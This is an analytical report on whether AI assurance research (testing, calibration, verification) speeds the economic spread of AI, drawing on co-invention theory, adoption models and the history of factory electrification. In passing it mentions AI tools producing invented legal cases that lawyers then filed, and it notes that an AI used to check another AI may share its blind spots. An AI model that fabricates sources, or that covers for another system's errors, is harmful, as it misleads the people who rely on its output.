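# Does reliability and assurance research speed the spread of AI?

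## The question and its terms

A general purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention by its users. Electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and many economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). Such technologies have taken decades to spread. Economists attribute much of the delay to co-invention, the work users must do before they benefit from the technology, such as finding applications, rewriting procedures and reorganising the firm. Research on testing, verification and robustness may do part of this work for AI. If so, the largest effect of the research may be to make AI more valuable and speed its spread, and anyone assessing whether it makes the world safer must weigh the extra use against the risk removed.

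A tool sold by Epic, a maker of health-record software, illustrates the problem. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One cause was a variable that recorded whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. It was an excellent sign of sepsis in old records because a physician had already spotted the condition, but a tool meant to raise the alarm first could not have that information at the bedside. Software that catches one case in three might still be worth having if the staff knew which alerts to believe, but they had no easy way to tell.

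### Terms

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish general purpose technologies from inventions that are simply useful everywhere. The light bulb raised productivity in almost every workplace, but the growth stopped once everyone had light bulbs. The electric dynamo raised productivity for much longer because it kept improving and led factory owners to rearrange their factories. Baily and colleagues judge that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) shares the dynamo's traits, though they leave open how fast the gains will come.

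Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through the economy. The two can differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but this report is concerned with the same gap between trying a technology and depending on it.

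The idea of co-invention comes from Bresnahan and Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), a study of how businesses adopted new kinds of computer system. They argue that technical progress alone rarely makes an invention economically important. Users make it more valuable "through their own experimentation and discovery", and because that process is complex and uncertain, it can delay everything else. Duke Hospital's Sepsis Watch, which addresses the same disease as Epic's tool, is an example from AI. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes its successful introduction to the interaction between the technical system and the hospital's staff and their expertise.

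Assurance research covers how to make a system dependable and how to show that it is. It includes testing, verification, robustness, monitoring, safeguards and calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Verification means checking that a particular output or system is correct, whether by people, software or formal proof.

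Capability is also distinct from reliability. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do at all. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what its users want across repeated runs and changed conditions. An average score can hide differences in reliability. For example, two systems might each succeed nine times in ten, but one always fails on the same recognisable kind of case while the other fails at random. They are equally capable on that measure, but a firm can build a procedure around only the first.

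Failures also differ in kind. Everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad customer service, are frequent and visible, and the user bears most of the harm. Severe failures are rare and very damaging, and the harm often falls on others. The sepsis tool fits neither category neatly, because its errors were frequent but patients bore the harm. A firm has its own reasons to pay for fewer everyday failures, but much weaker reasons to pay for fewer severe ones.

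### Whether assurance research is co-invention

Co-invention in the strict sense is done by users, and some assurance work plainly qualifies, because users invent the procedures that make a technology they bought usable. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, hospital officials must tailor any AI software to their clinical setting and validate it before relying on it, and staff must keep monitoring it afterwards, all at significant cost. The US military does the same on a larger scale. The Department of Defense (2025) has written its own guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems, and warns there that comprehensive testing in the traditional style is no longer feasible for many AI components.

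But laboratories and universities do much of the assurance research, often without a particular user in mind. A new calibration method, for example, is better described as a complementary invention, one that lowers the cost of the co-invention users must still do. Baily and colleagues note in passing that some inventions make a general purpose technology itself more effective. Their example is cloud computing, which reduced the time computers stood idle. It came mainly from suppliers, and it made a great deal of invention by users cheaper. Assurance research might play a similar role for AI.

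A general method, once published, serves every user, whereas each hospital must repeat its own validation. But the general method cannot replace all the local work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, so learning to use AI has to happen sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm. A better model is not enough either. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior*, a 2026 preprint, re-examines twelve published deployments of clinical AI, including a second version of Epic's sepsis model, which it scores at 0.82 to 0.92 for telling septic patients from others (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet it also describes accurate systems whose alerts clinicians acknowledge only to dismiss them, and attributes this to hospitals not deciding who acts on an alert and who answers for the result. If that is right, assurance research removes one of several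 obstacles to adoption, and in some hospitals a different obstacle is the limiting one.

The claim that assurance research speeds diffusion treats assurance and capability as complements. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises the gain from adding the other, and substitutes if it lowers that gain. Assurance and capability could also be substitutes, for example when a model errs so rarely that a checking tool has little to catch.

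### Three routes from assurance to diffusion

Assurance research could speed diffusion by making a system's output easier to trust or check (the trust route), by improving how systems are trained (the training route), or by preventing accidents that would turn the public and legislators against AI (the backlash route).

An invented example shows how the trust route works. Suppose an insurance clerk takes ten minutes to decide a claim, while a model takes seconds and is right 95 times in 100. Wrong decisions are so expensive that the company will not accept any. If nobody can tell which five decisions are wrong, the clerk must redo all 100, which takes 1,000 minutes, and the model saves no time. If a confidence score flags ten doubtful claims, including all five errors, the clerk redoes only those ten and the company saves 900 minutes, even though the model is no more capable than before.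 A real confidence score would probably be less accurate, but the example also suggests that the trust route should be weak where users can see at a glance whether the output is good enough, or where mistakes do little harm.

On the training route, the tools that find a system's faults also help to remove them. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra restates Narayanan's argument that a system such as a self-driving car must operate in real conditions to encounter failures it can learn from. Developers have to wait for those failures, and people may be unwilling to be test subjects in the meantime. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because a lost game hurts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the same loop of trial and correction took more than two decades for self-driving cars, since safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.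 A test that brought out failures in simulation or under close supervision would shorten the wait and supply material for the next round of training. To the extent that this happens, assurance research is a form of capability research, and it would speed diffusion even if no user read a test report.

The backlash route is political, and its usual precedent is nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nuclear accidents, whose harm people felt locally, produced a backlash that most observers think severely hobbled the technology. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, similarly writes in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) that a couple of major incidents undid decades of progress, and that AI's public standing is already fragile. Both are passing remarks about one industry, and the effect of preventing a backlash is hard to measure because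 it consists of accidents that did not happen and laws that nobody passed. Regulation also does not always slow a technology. When the US Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registrations and certified pilots rose quickly, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the new legal clarity.

The routes also differ in who benefits. A company that can check its claims cheaply keeps the saving, so it will pay for the tool. Preventing a disaster benefits every firm in the industry, including those that spent nothing on prevention, so each firm is tempted to let the others pay.

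### The positions

Kraprayoon (2025) makes the most direct claim that a lack of assurance is holding back AI adoption, in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Kraprayoon reports that only 32% of Americans trust AI and argues that this limited trust will slow valuable uses. He therefore asks the US government to fund research on evaluating models, securing hardware and managing systems of many AI agents (models that act on their own). His evidence is a poll and a plausible mechanism, with no measured case in which assurance research led to faster adoption. Kraprayoon concedes that companies will fix the failures that hurt their sales, and wants public money for the work they neglect, such as defending AI infrastructure against hostile states. But companies neglect this work because customers aren't asking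 for it, so its absence is probably not what is holding customers back. The better case for the work is that it prevents severe failures. If it speeds adoption at all, it does so by preventing the backlash those failures would cause.

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, limits the claim to safety-critical uses, where a failure would harm people or the environment. Carchidi argues that machine learning will have sharply limited economic effects until it comes with guarantees of performance, which means accurate outputs and the same output every time for the same input. Carchidi adds that since about 2023 making models work has largely been left to the organisations that use them, which rearrange their workflows around limitations they poorly understand. This is co-invention, and Carchidi objects that users are doing too much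 of it because developers did too little testing. Carchidi proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which joins machine learning to explicit rules and logic. The money would go towards a different kind of system more than towards better checks for the present kind.

The US government's position is narrower than either. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 puts adoption and robustness research under separate headings. The adoption passage, which CNAS reprints, calls slow uptake in large, established organisations the bottleneck, and partly blames it on distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. It proposes national standards, measurements of productivity, and places to try AI out under relaxed rules. The plan ties research on interpretability (explaining why a model produced a given output), control and robustness to high-stakes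 national security, where unpredictable systems are hard to use. So the plan supports the view that assurance research enables adoption in defence, but for hospitals or farms it supports only the view that standards and trials do.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this causal account but are far less troubled by the delay. They had earlier compiled about 50 applications in which software predicts something about a person, such as criminal risk or child maltreatment, in order to make a decision. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. They argue that safety is a major reason, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate in testing all the conditions it will encounter. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce the resulting limits on how fast AI is adopted, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to remain the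 norm wherever errors have serious consequences. They also approve of it, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems. They do expect auditing methods to improve. They disagree with Kraprayoon and Carchidi mainly about whether the slow pace is a problem to fix, and less about whether assurance governs the pace in high-stakes uses.

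*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users decide how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked only at the most careful. Hospitals may hesitate over a sepsis predictor, but a study the paper cites found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Lawyers use such tools too, and some have filed invented cases as a result. If AI spreads this way, assurance research has less adoption to unlock, and its value lies more in reducing harm from use that would happen anyway. However, the medical example weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case less than it seems to, because it involves a use that is already easy to check. The AI Futures Project describes a doctor who types in a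 treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing, and who can judge the answer and is free to ignore it. This is little evidence about uses in which nobody reviews the answer.

Developers can see assurance as purely an expense. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that riskier AI firms must outcompete safer ones, as some fear, though they grant that this has often happened in other industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, because firms could push the cost of accidents onto other people. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, the most careful of the four companies they compare, leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety caused the difference, but four companies are a small sample, and Cruise's losses came partly from a regulator with the power to take its cars off the road.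 Careless firms may still profit where nobody has that power, or where harm is hard to trace to a product, for which Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example.

The last position is that some deployment should be slower, so research that speeds it up does harm. Mary Cummings, a defence analyst whose argument Carchidi reports, comes closest to holding it. Cummings notes that military drones had thirty years of sustained research and development, while generative AI had none and skipped the middle stages of testing, in which engineers learn a technology's limits from its early failures. Cummings concludes that generative AI should have no part in controlling any weapon. Cummings objects to the lack of testing, not to assurance research. The worry about assurance research arises when it only partly succeeds. A test result can persuade a buyer that a system is ready for work it cannot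 yet do safely, and people who believe something has become safer may use it more, or less carefully, which is known as risk compensation.

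## Economic models of adoption

Kraprayoon and Carchidi expect assurance to lead firms to use AI in ways they now avoid, while the AI Futures Project points to doctors and lawyers who used AI without waiting for assurance. Both could be right about different uses. Economic models help to distinguish these uses because the economist has to state what each party pays and earns before working out who adopts AI.

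### Invention by suppliers and users

The standard model of a general purpose technology is in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995). One industry supplies the technology, as chipmakers supply processors, and many other industries use it. The supplier decides how far to improve the technology, and each using industry decides how much to spend on developing applications. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that research in the using industries becomes more productive as the technology improves, which they call innovational complementarity. A faster processor makes it more worthwhile to write software that needs the speed, and that software makes customers willing to pay for an even faster processor. Each side therefore invests more when it expects the other to invest more.

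The same dependence leads both sides to invest too little. Suppose a supplier could develop a better processor for 6, and one industry could then spend 3 to build an application worth 10. Together they would gain 1. But if they split the 10 evenly, the supplier would receive less than it spent, so it does not develop the processor. If a second industry has the same prospects, the supplier receives 10 and goes ahead, and each industry gains 2. Each industry's readiness to build applications therefore benefits the other, but neither counts that benefit when it sets its research budget. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if suppliers and users deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both will innovate too little and too late. Both are slowed further because each has difficulty forecasting what the other will invent.

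Assurance research fits on both sides of this model, since users do some of it and suppliers do the rest. Either way, the model implies that the research speeds diffusion by raising the return to someone else's investment, and that firms will do less of it than would be best for the economy as a whole. But the same is true of any complementary invention, including cheaper data centres, so the model gives no reason to think assurance matters more than the others.

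Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, adds a problem of knowledge. An inventor may not know that a complementary invention is coming, or who is working on it. Let A be an invention that costs r to develop and is worth V(A) alone, and let V(A,B) be the extra value it has in combination with another invention, B. If the inventor would receive a share s of that extra value, and gives a probability k to finding a suitable B, the expected return is

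V(A) + s × k × V(A,B) − r.

A method for checking AI output is worth almost nothing without an AI system to check, so V(A) is close to zero and the return depends entirely on the middle term. If the joint value is 20, the inventor's share is half and the research costs 4, the work is profitable only when k is above 40%. Bresnahan argues that k rises once B is on the market, because other inventors can then study it. This suggests that commercial assurance research will mostly follow AI deployment, since before then nobody knows which uses need checking. This delay may partly explain Carchidi's complaint that users are having to do testing that should have come earlier.

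### When checking complements capability

A simple test shows whether capability and assurance are complements. Let V(capability, assurance) be the value of an AI system to its user. The two are complements if

V(high, high) − V(low, high) > V(high, low) − V(low, low).

The left side is the gain from a more capable system when assurance is good, and the right side is the gain when assurance is poor. If the inequality is reversed, capability and assurance are substitutes.

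In an invented case, a success is worth 10 to the user and an uncaught failure is worth −200. A failure the user catches is worth 0, because the user throws the output away and does the task the old way at no loss. Checking subtracts 2 per task and catches 90% of failures. The user can also decline to use the AI, which is worth 0.

| Success rate | Value per task without the check | Value per task with the check | Best choice |
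|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −95 | −7 | Do not use the AI (0) |
| 90% | −11 | 5 | Use it with the check (5) |
| 99% | 7.9 | 7.7 | Use it without the check (7.9) |

At a success rate of 90%, 100 tasks produce 90 successes that bring in 900 and 10 failures that cost 2,000, for a loss of 1,100. If a check makes nine of the ten failures harmless, the remaining failure costs 200 and the checks cost another 200, which leaves a profit of 500.

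When the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, capability and assurance are complements, because a user with the check gains 5 while a user without it still declines the AI and gains nothing. They become substitutes from 90% to 99%, where the user without the check gains 7.9 and the user with it, who already had most of the benefit, gains only 2.9.

The AI is worth using once it succeeds 73% of the time with the check, or 95% of the time without it. Assurance speeds adoption only between these two rates, where people would use the AI only with the check. The check is most valuable at the top of this range. Between 95% and 99%, people would use the AI anyway, and the check only makes their use safer. Above about 99%, the check is no longer worth its price.

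*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) develops a more general model in which a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking and redoes any task in which they find an error. The three outcomes are again no delegation, delegation with checking, and delegation without checking. A small change in the ability of the AI or the worker can abruptly switch the worker's choice from one to another. These jumps arise whenever checking takes effort, whatever cost formulas the model uses. With AI, the worker's skill at checking also matters, whereas before AI only their speed at the task did.

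The middle band moves to higher success rates as the stakes rise. If an uncaught failure costs 5, as it might for a draft advertising slogan, people adopt without a check once the system is right a third of the time, and the check affects adoption only for success rates between 24% and 33%. If a failure costs 2,000, the band runs from 96% to 99.5%. The same system can therefore be reliable enough for one office to adopt without a check but too unreliable for another to adopt even with one.

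In this example, cheaper checks mostly make existing use safer, while more accurate checks mostly bring in new uses. If researchers cut the price of the check from 2 to 0.2, the success rate at which the AI becomes worth using falls modestly, from 73% to 67%, but users go on checking until the system is right 99.9% of the time. If the price instead stays at 2 and the check catches 99% of failures, the AI becomes worth using at a success rate of only 33%.

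### Uneven reliability

The example treats every task as equally risky. Real systems are strong on some tasks and weak on others that look much the same. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models this unevenness in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). He compares such a system to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The short spans are stiff and safe, while the long ones sag. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox. A walker who tolerates an average of at most 6 metres is right to stay off, although an engineer who averaged the spans would have called the bridge safe.

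In the formal version, Gans places tasks along a line so that similar tasks are close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and must interpolate in the gaps between them. Correct answers vary irregularly along the line, so the expected error is greatest in the middle of a gap. If a task lies at distances a and b from the known points on either side, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b). In a gap of length 6, the expected squared error is 1.5 in the middle and averages 1 across the gap.

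The user earns 1 − (squared error)/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is high where mistakes do little harm or are easy to check, and low where they do a lot of harm. Gans first considers a user who must decide whether to rely on the AI without knowing how good it is at the task. If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average task lies in a gap of length 2/λ and has an expected squared error of 1/(3λ). This "blind" user therefore adopts only when the ratio R = 3λq is at least 1. More capable systems have a higher λ and so a higher R.

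A calibrated user can see the expected error before each task and relies on the AI only where it is small enough. Gans's formulas give these values:

| R | Value to a blind user | Value to a calibrated user | Share of tasks a calibrated user gives to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 (indifferent) | 0.34 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.50 (uses it for everything) | 0.55 | 88% |

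Doubling R from 0.5 to 1 is worth 0.16 to the calibrated user and nothing to the blind one. Doubling it again to 2 is worth about 0.2 to the calibrated user and 0.5 to the blind one. By the test above, capability and calibration are complements below the threshold for blind adoption and substitutes above it. This is Gans's main result on the subject, and it matches the checking example despite quite different assumptions.

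Gans also proves that the return to calibration always shrinks as reliability rises, but the comparison is with someone who relies on the AI for every task, even at a loss. For a user who is free to refuse the AI, the value of calibration rises from 0.18 at the lowest reliability in the table to 0.34 at the threshold, then falls to 0.05 at the highest.

The last column of the table implies that calibration can both increase and reduce AI use. It brings in users who would otherwise have stayed away, but it also leads people who were already using the AI for everything to stop using it for the worst 12% of tasks. Both changes make users better off, so measuring the success of assurance research by the volume of AI use would wrongly count the second as a failure.

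Gans separates calibration from what he calls regularity, which means closing the worst gaps in what a system can do. On the bridge, this would mean moving the pylons until every span was 5 metres. The average span would not change, but the walker with a limit of 6 metres could now cross. A developer can do the same for an AI system by testing it to find clusters of failures and collecting training data in those areas. This is the training route from assurance to diffusion. As systems improve, calibration loses value, but closing the remaining gaps becomes more valuable relative to improving the system everywhere. Assurance research that feeds into training could therefore stay valuable long after confidence scores become redundant.

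Users can also learn by trial which tasks the system does well and which it does badly. Gans calls this mastery and shows that it is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. A user put off by early failures may also stop trying and never find the tasks the system does well. This trial and error is an example of the slow, costly co-invention that Bresnahan and Greenstein described. Each firm would have to do less of it if the developer supplied a good confidence signal.

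Gans's later version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), focuses less on gaps in knowledge and more on the difference between a public benchmark and a particular workplace. A benchmark scores a system on one mix of tasks, and each organisation has its own mix. A system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. In the bridge version, experience is always worse than the average suggests, but here it can also be better. Gans therefore now advises organisations to audit their own tasks before they commit, and developers to publish results by category of task so that buyers can reweight them. This assurance work takes fewer resources than new methods of calibration, and users would do much of it.

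### Work with many steps

An error rate that is tolerable in a single answer may be too high for a long task. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure spoils the result, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Reaching 90% for the whole task requires about 99.5% per step. These figures assume that failures are independent. If failures cluster in a few hard tasks, more of the other tasks will succeed.

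Economists call this an O-ring process, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Michael Kremer proposed the model in 1993. The economist David Autor, in a passage reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), points out that making any one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. In the 20-step task, raising one step's reliability from 95% to 99% adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall success rate if the other steps are at 95%, but 3.3 points if they are at 99%.

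Assurance may remain necessary as models improve, because customers give better systems longer work. Suppose the payoffs in the checking example apply to a whole 20-step task, with one check at the end. The check determines adoption when the system's success rate on the task is between 73% and 95%, which corresponds to roughly 98.5% to 99.8% on each step. Longer tasks raise this per-step range, so a system that needs no checking on single questions may still need it on long assignments.

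Checking every step helps a great deal if the AI can try again. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and a check catches nine failures in ten, retrying raises the success rate of the whole task from 36% to about 90%, provided that each attempt is independent of the last. But if each check costs 2, a firm would spend about 42 on checks to earn 10. Whether firms give long tasks to AI therefore depends heavily on how much checking costs and how often they must do it.

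*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A firm can join neighbouring steps into a chain that the AI carries out without interruption. A worker checks only the output of the last step, so checking is a fixed cost per chain. The only drawback of adding a step is a lower chance that the whole chain succeeds.

Their example is a data scientist who has to analyse data and then draft a report. With invented numbers, the analysis takes 6 minutes by hand and any check of AI output takes 10. After a failed check, the AI tries again and the data scientist checks again. The AI succeeds at the analysis 80% of the time and at the report 90% of the time. If the AI did only the analysis, checking would take 12.5 minutes on average, so the data scientist should do that step by hand. But if the AI is going to draft the report anyway,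 doing the analysis by hand brings the total to about 17 minutes, while giving both steps to the AI and checking only the report takes about 14. The AI takes over a step at which the human is better, because this saves 6 minutes of manual work and adds only about 3 minutes of checking. If a check took more than about 22 minutes, the added checking would outweigh the time saved and the data scientist would take the analysis back, so in this case faster verification moves work to the AI.

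Demirer and colleagues find that gains from better AI arrive unevenly. Small improvements may have little effect while they leave the best arrangement of the work unchanged. Once quality passes a threshold, longer chains become worthwhile and the firm reorganises several steps at once. They connect this with the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology brings little measured gain at first and much more after firms have reorganised around it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar result with a different model. In it, the qualities of different tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that are not automated. Automating one task frees time for the rest, which changes the return to automating each of them. Firms may therefore have to automate several tasks together even when the machines improve smoothly.

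If these models are right, reliability could still matter even when a study finds no rise in adoption after a modest gain in reliability, because the gain may have fallen just short of a threshold. This makes the claim hard to test, since its supporters can always say that the threshold is a little higher.

Demirer and colleagues offer some evidence for their mechanism. They matched occupational tasks to ratings of what AI can do and to data on what people use AI for, and took the order of the steps partly from documented business processes and partly from a language model. People gave AI unbroken runs of steps more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours went to AI were more likely to go to AI themselves. People used AI for fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered through the job. This supports the idea that firms consider chains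 of steps together when deciding what to give AI, but the data do not isolate the cost or accuracy of checking, so they are not direct evidence about assurance research.

### Deployment without verification

All these models assume that a user who cannot trust an AI system will decline to use it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the main argument against that assumption by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge reduce the cost of automation. The cost of verification depends on human experts, and in the model it equals the expert's wage multiplied by the time an error takes to appear, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad.

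In the model, a firm automates a task whenever AI is cheaper than a worker. The task counts as verifiable if checking it costs less than the firm is willing to spend. These two conditions define four zones. In two of them, AI is still too expensive, so people do the work whether or not it can be verified. In the third, automation and verification are both affordable, and firms use AI safely. In the fourth, which Catalini and colleagues call the runaway risk zone, automation is affordable but verification is not. The firm deploys the AI unverified because its own expected loss from failures is smaller than the cost of checking.

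The checking example shows how this happens. Suppose again that the AI succeeds 90% of the time and an uncaught failure costs 200, but the firm bears only 20 of that and others bear the rest. Over 100 tasks, the check would cost the firm 200 and save it only 180, so the firm skips it. The firm still deploys the AI because using it unchecked earns 700, but others lose 1,800, which leaves a combined loss of 1,100. If the firm bore the whole cost of each failure, it would use the system only with the check.

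In this situation, a better or cheaper check does not speed adoption, because adoption has already happened. The check may reduce the damage, but only if it is cheap enough for the firm to want it.

The models therefore differ mostly in who bears the loss from a failure. The models in which assurance leads to adoption suit a user who bears the loss, such as a firm whose own accounts depend on the output. The model of Catalini and colleagues suits a firm that can leave the loss with customers or the public. Catalini and colleagues argue that deployers would be willing to spend more on verification if they had to pay for the damage or insure against it. In the example, a firm that must bear the whole 200 goes back to using the check. A rule making deployers liable in this way would create a demand for assurance research that the market does not now provide, and the research would affect whether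 firms adopt AI only once that demand existed.

Catalini and colleagues conclude more than their own account of early adoption supports. In their equations, whether a firm deploys AI depends only on the cost of automation, so verification can change how much of the output is sound but never how much AI firms use. Yet they also attribute the early pattern of adoption to ease of checking, since the first popular uses were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. If ease of checking decided where AI spread first, verification does affect adoption. Their historical examples also only partly support the argument. In 2021, the property company Zillow closed a business that bought houses at prices set with the help of an algorithm, after the algorithm had valued many of them too highly. Zillow bore that loss itself, so the case shows a firm misjudging an unverified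 system rather than choosing to leave the risk with others.

Catalini and colleagues are more persuasive on AI that checks other AI. This is the obvious way to make verification cheap, but the two systems may share blind spots if they share training data or design. Suppose a buyer believes that an automated check catches 90% of failures, but it catches only 50% because it tends to miss the same errors that the first system makes. If the first system succeeds on 90% of tasks, the buyer expects to earn 5 per task and instead loses 3, so assurance has sped adoption but made the adopter worse off. Catalini and colleagues assume that the two systems' errors are highly correlated but do not estimate the correlation, so the size of the problem is unknown.

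They also expect human checking to grow more expensive. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes the routine tasks, fewer juniors will become experts who can check its output. Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. If it does not, the rising cost of human checking would push more tasks into the runaway risk zone, and tools that reduce the need for experts would become increasingly valuable.

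One of their policy proposals is that institutions limit total risk by restricting the use of AI according to how well aligned the systems are and how much of their output people verify. Under such a limit, if the verified share of output rises from 50% to 75%, the unverified share halves and firms may deploy twice as much AI. If they do, total risk stays the same, and the whole benefit of better verification goes into more use.

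### What the models leave out

These models show that whether assurance and capability are complements depends on the success rate, the cost of failure, the length of the task and who pays. They do not establish which of these conditions hold for present uses of AI, so conclusions about those uses depend on the values assumed. For a system that is right nine times in ten, assurance hardly matters if the cost of a failure is set at 5 but is essential if it is set at 200.

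Most of these models also assume that the user already knows the system's success rate, at least on average, but much assurance research exists to measure that rate. Suppose a buyer thinks it equally likely that a system succeeds 90% or 99% of the time, with the payoffs of the earlier example and no check available. The expected value is −1.55 per task, so the buyer declines. A test that revealed the true rate would lead the buyer to adopt the system if the rate were 99% and decline it if the rate were 90%. But if the buyer had begun with 80% confidence in the higher figure, the expected value would be 4.1, and the buyer would have adopted without a test. The test could then only reduce adoption, by exposing the one system in five that is not good enough. Better information therefore speeds adoption among sceptical buyers and slows it among trusting ones, and economic theory cannot determine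 which are more common. The models also assume that people respond sensibly to what they know about error rates, which experiments on human users can test.

Another simplification is the assumption that capability and assurance vary independently. Gans points out that letting an AI system search a body of documents can both improve its competence in weak areas and produce a useful warning when the documents contain no support for an answer. Research of this kind changes both capability and assurance, so the test for complements cannot separate their effects.

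Finally, a check may establish that an output is correct without settling who is responsible for it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that the use of AI depends on whether responsibility can move between organisations as well as on the cost of verification. Their paper is theoretical and contains no measurements. For example, an accounting firm can buy, and later replace, AI software that extracts figures from documents. But it cannot hand over the signature on the audit, however accurate the software becomes, because the auditor remains responsible. Where law or professional rules fix responsibility, assurance research can reduce the work required before signing, but a person must still sign.

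## Historical case: electrification

In the economic models, whether assurance affects adoption depends on how much a failure costs and who pays for it. The electrification of the United States, now complete, shows how this worked out in one case. Early wiring caused building fires and insurers paid for much of the damage, so they wrote rules, funded tests and sent inspectors, all before most factories had electric power. But economic historians who explain why electrification took so long say little about fire or insurance.

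### Why factories were slow to benefit

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Paul David, who compared the dynamo with the computer in a 1990 article. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay written after David's death, cites the article's figures for twenty years after Edison's light bulb, when only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

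*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) covers the engineering side of electrification. In a factory of the 1880s, a steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines therefore stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. All the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use.

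Manufacturers began driving machinery with electricity in about 1883. At first they replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. From the 1890s some adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had a motor and a short shaft. A few firms tried unit drive before 1900, giving every machine its own motor and eliminating the shafts. Group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

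The saving in energy was too small to justify rebuilding a factory. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1%. Manufacturers gained more from removing the shafts, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and fit more equipment into the same building. Devine quotes an engineering professor, Francis Crocker, who reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Suppliers sold the motors, but factory owners had to work out the new layouts, which is an example of co-invention.

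Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give totals that imply the following shares:

| Year | Electric motors as a share of factory power | Share of electric motor capacity running on purchased power |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1904 | 12% | 28% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
| 1914 | 39% | 44% |
| 1919 | 55% | 57% |
| 1929 | 82% | 64% |

Devine's slightly different series puts the electric share in 1929 at 78%. Productivity took even longer to respond. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. The improvement reached nearly every branch of manufacturing.

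David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Old steam and water-powered plants still worked, so replacing them did not pay. The price of electricity from utilities fell substantially only after 1914–17, when large central power stations took over from generators in individual factories (see the last column of the table). In the 1920s, conditions favoured investment in new buildings designed for unit drive. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and after 1920 industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more in real terms than a decade earlier, which made labour-saving layouts more valuable.

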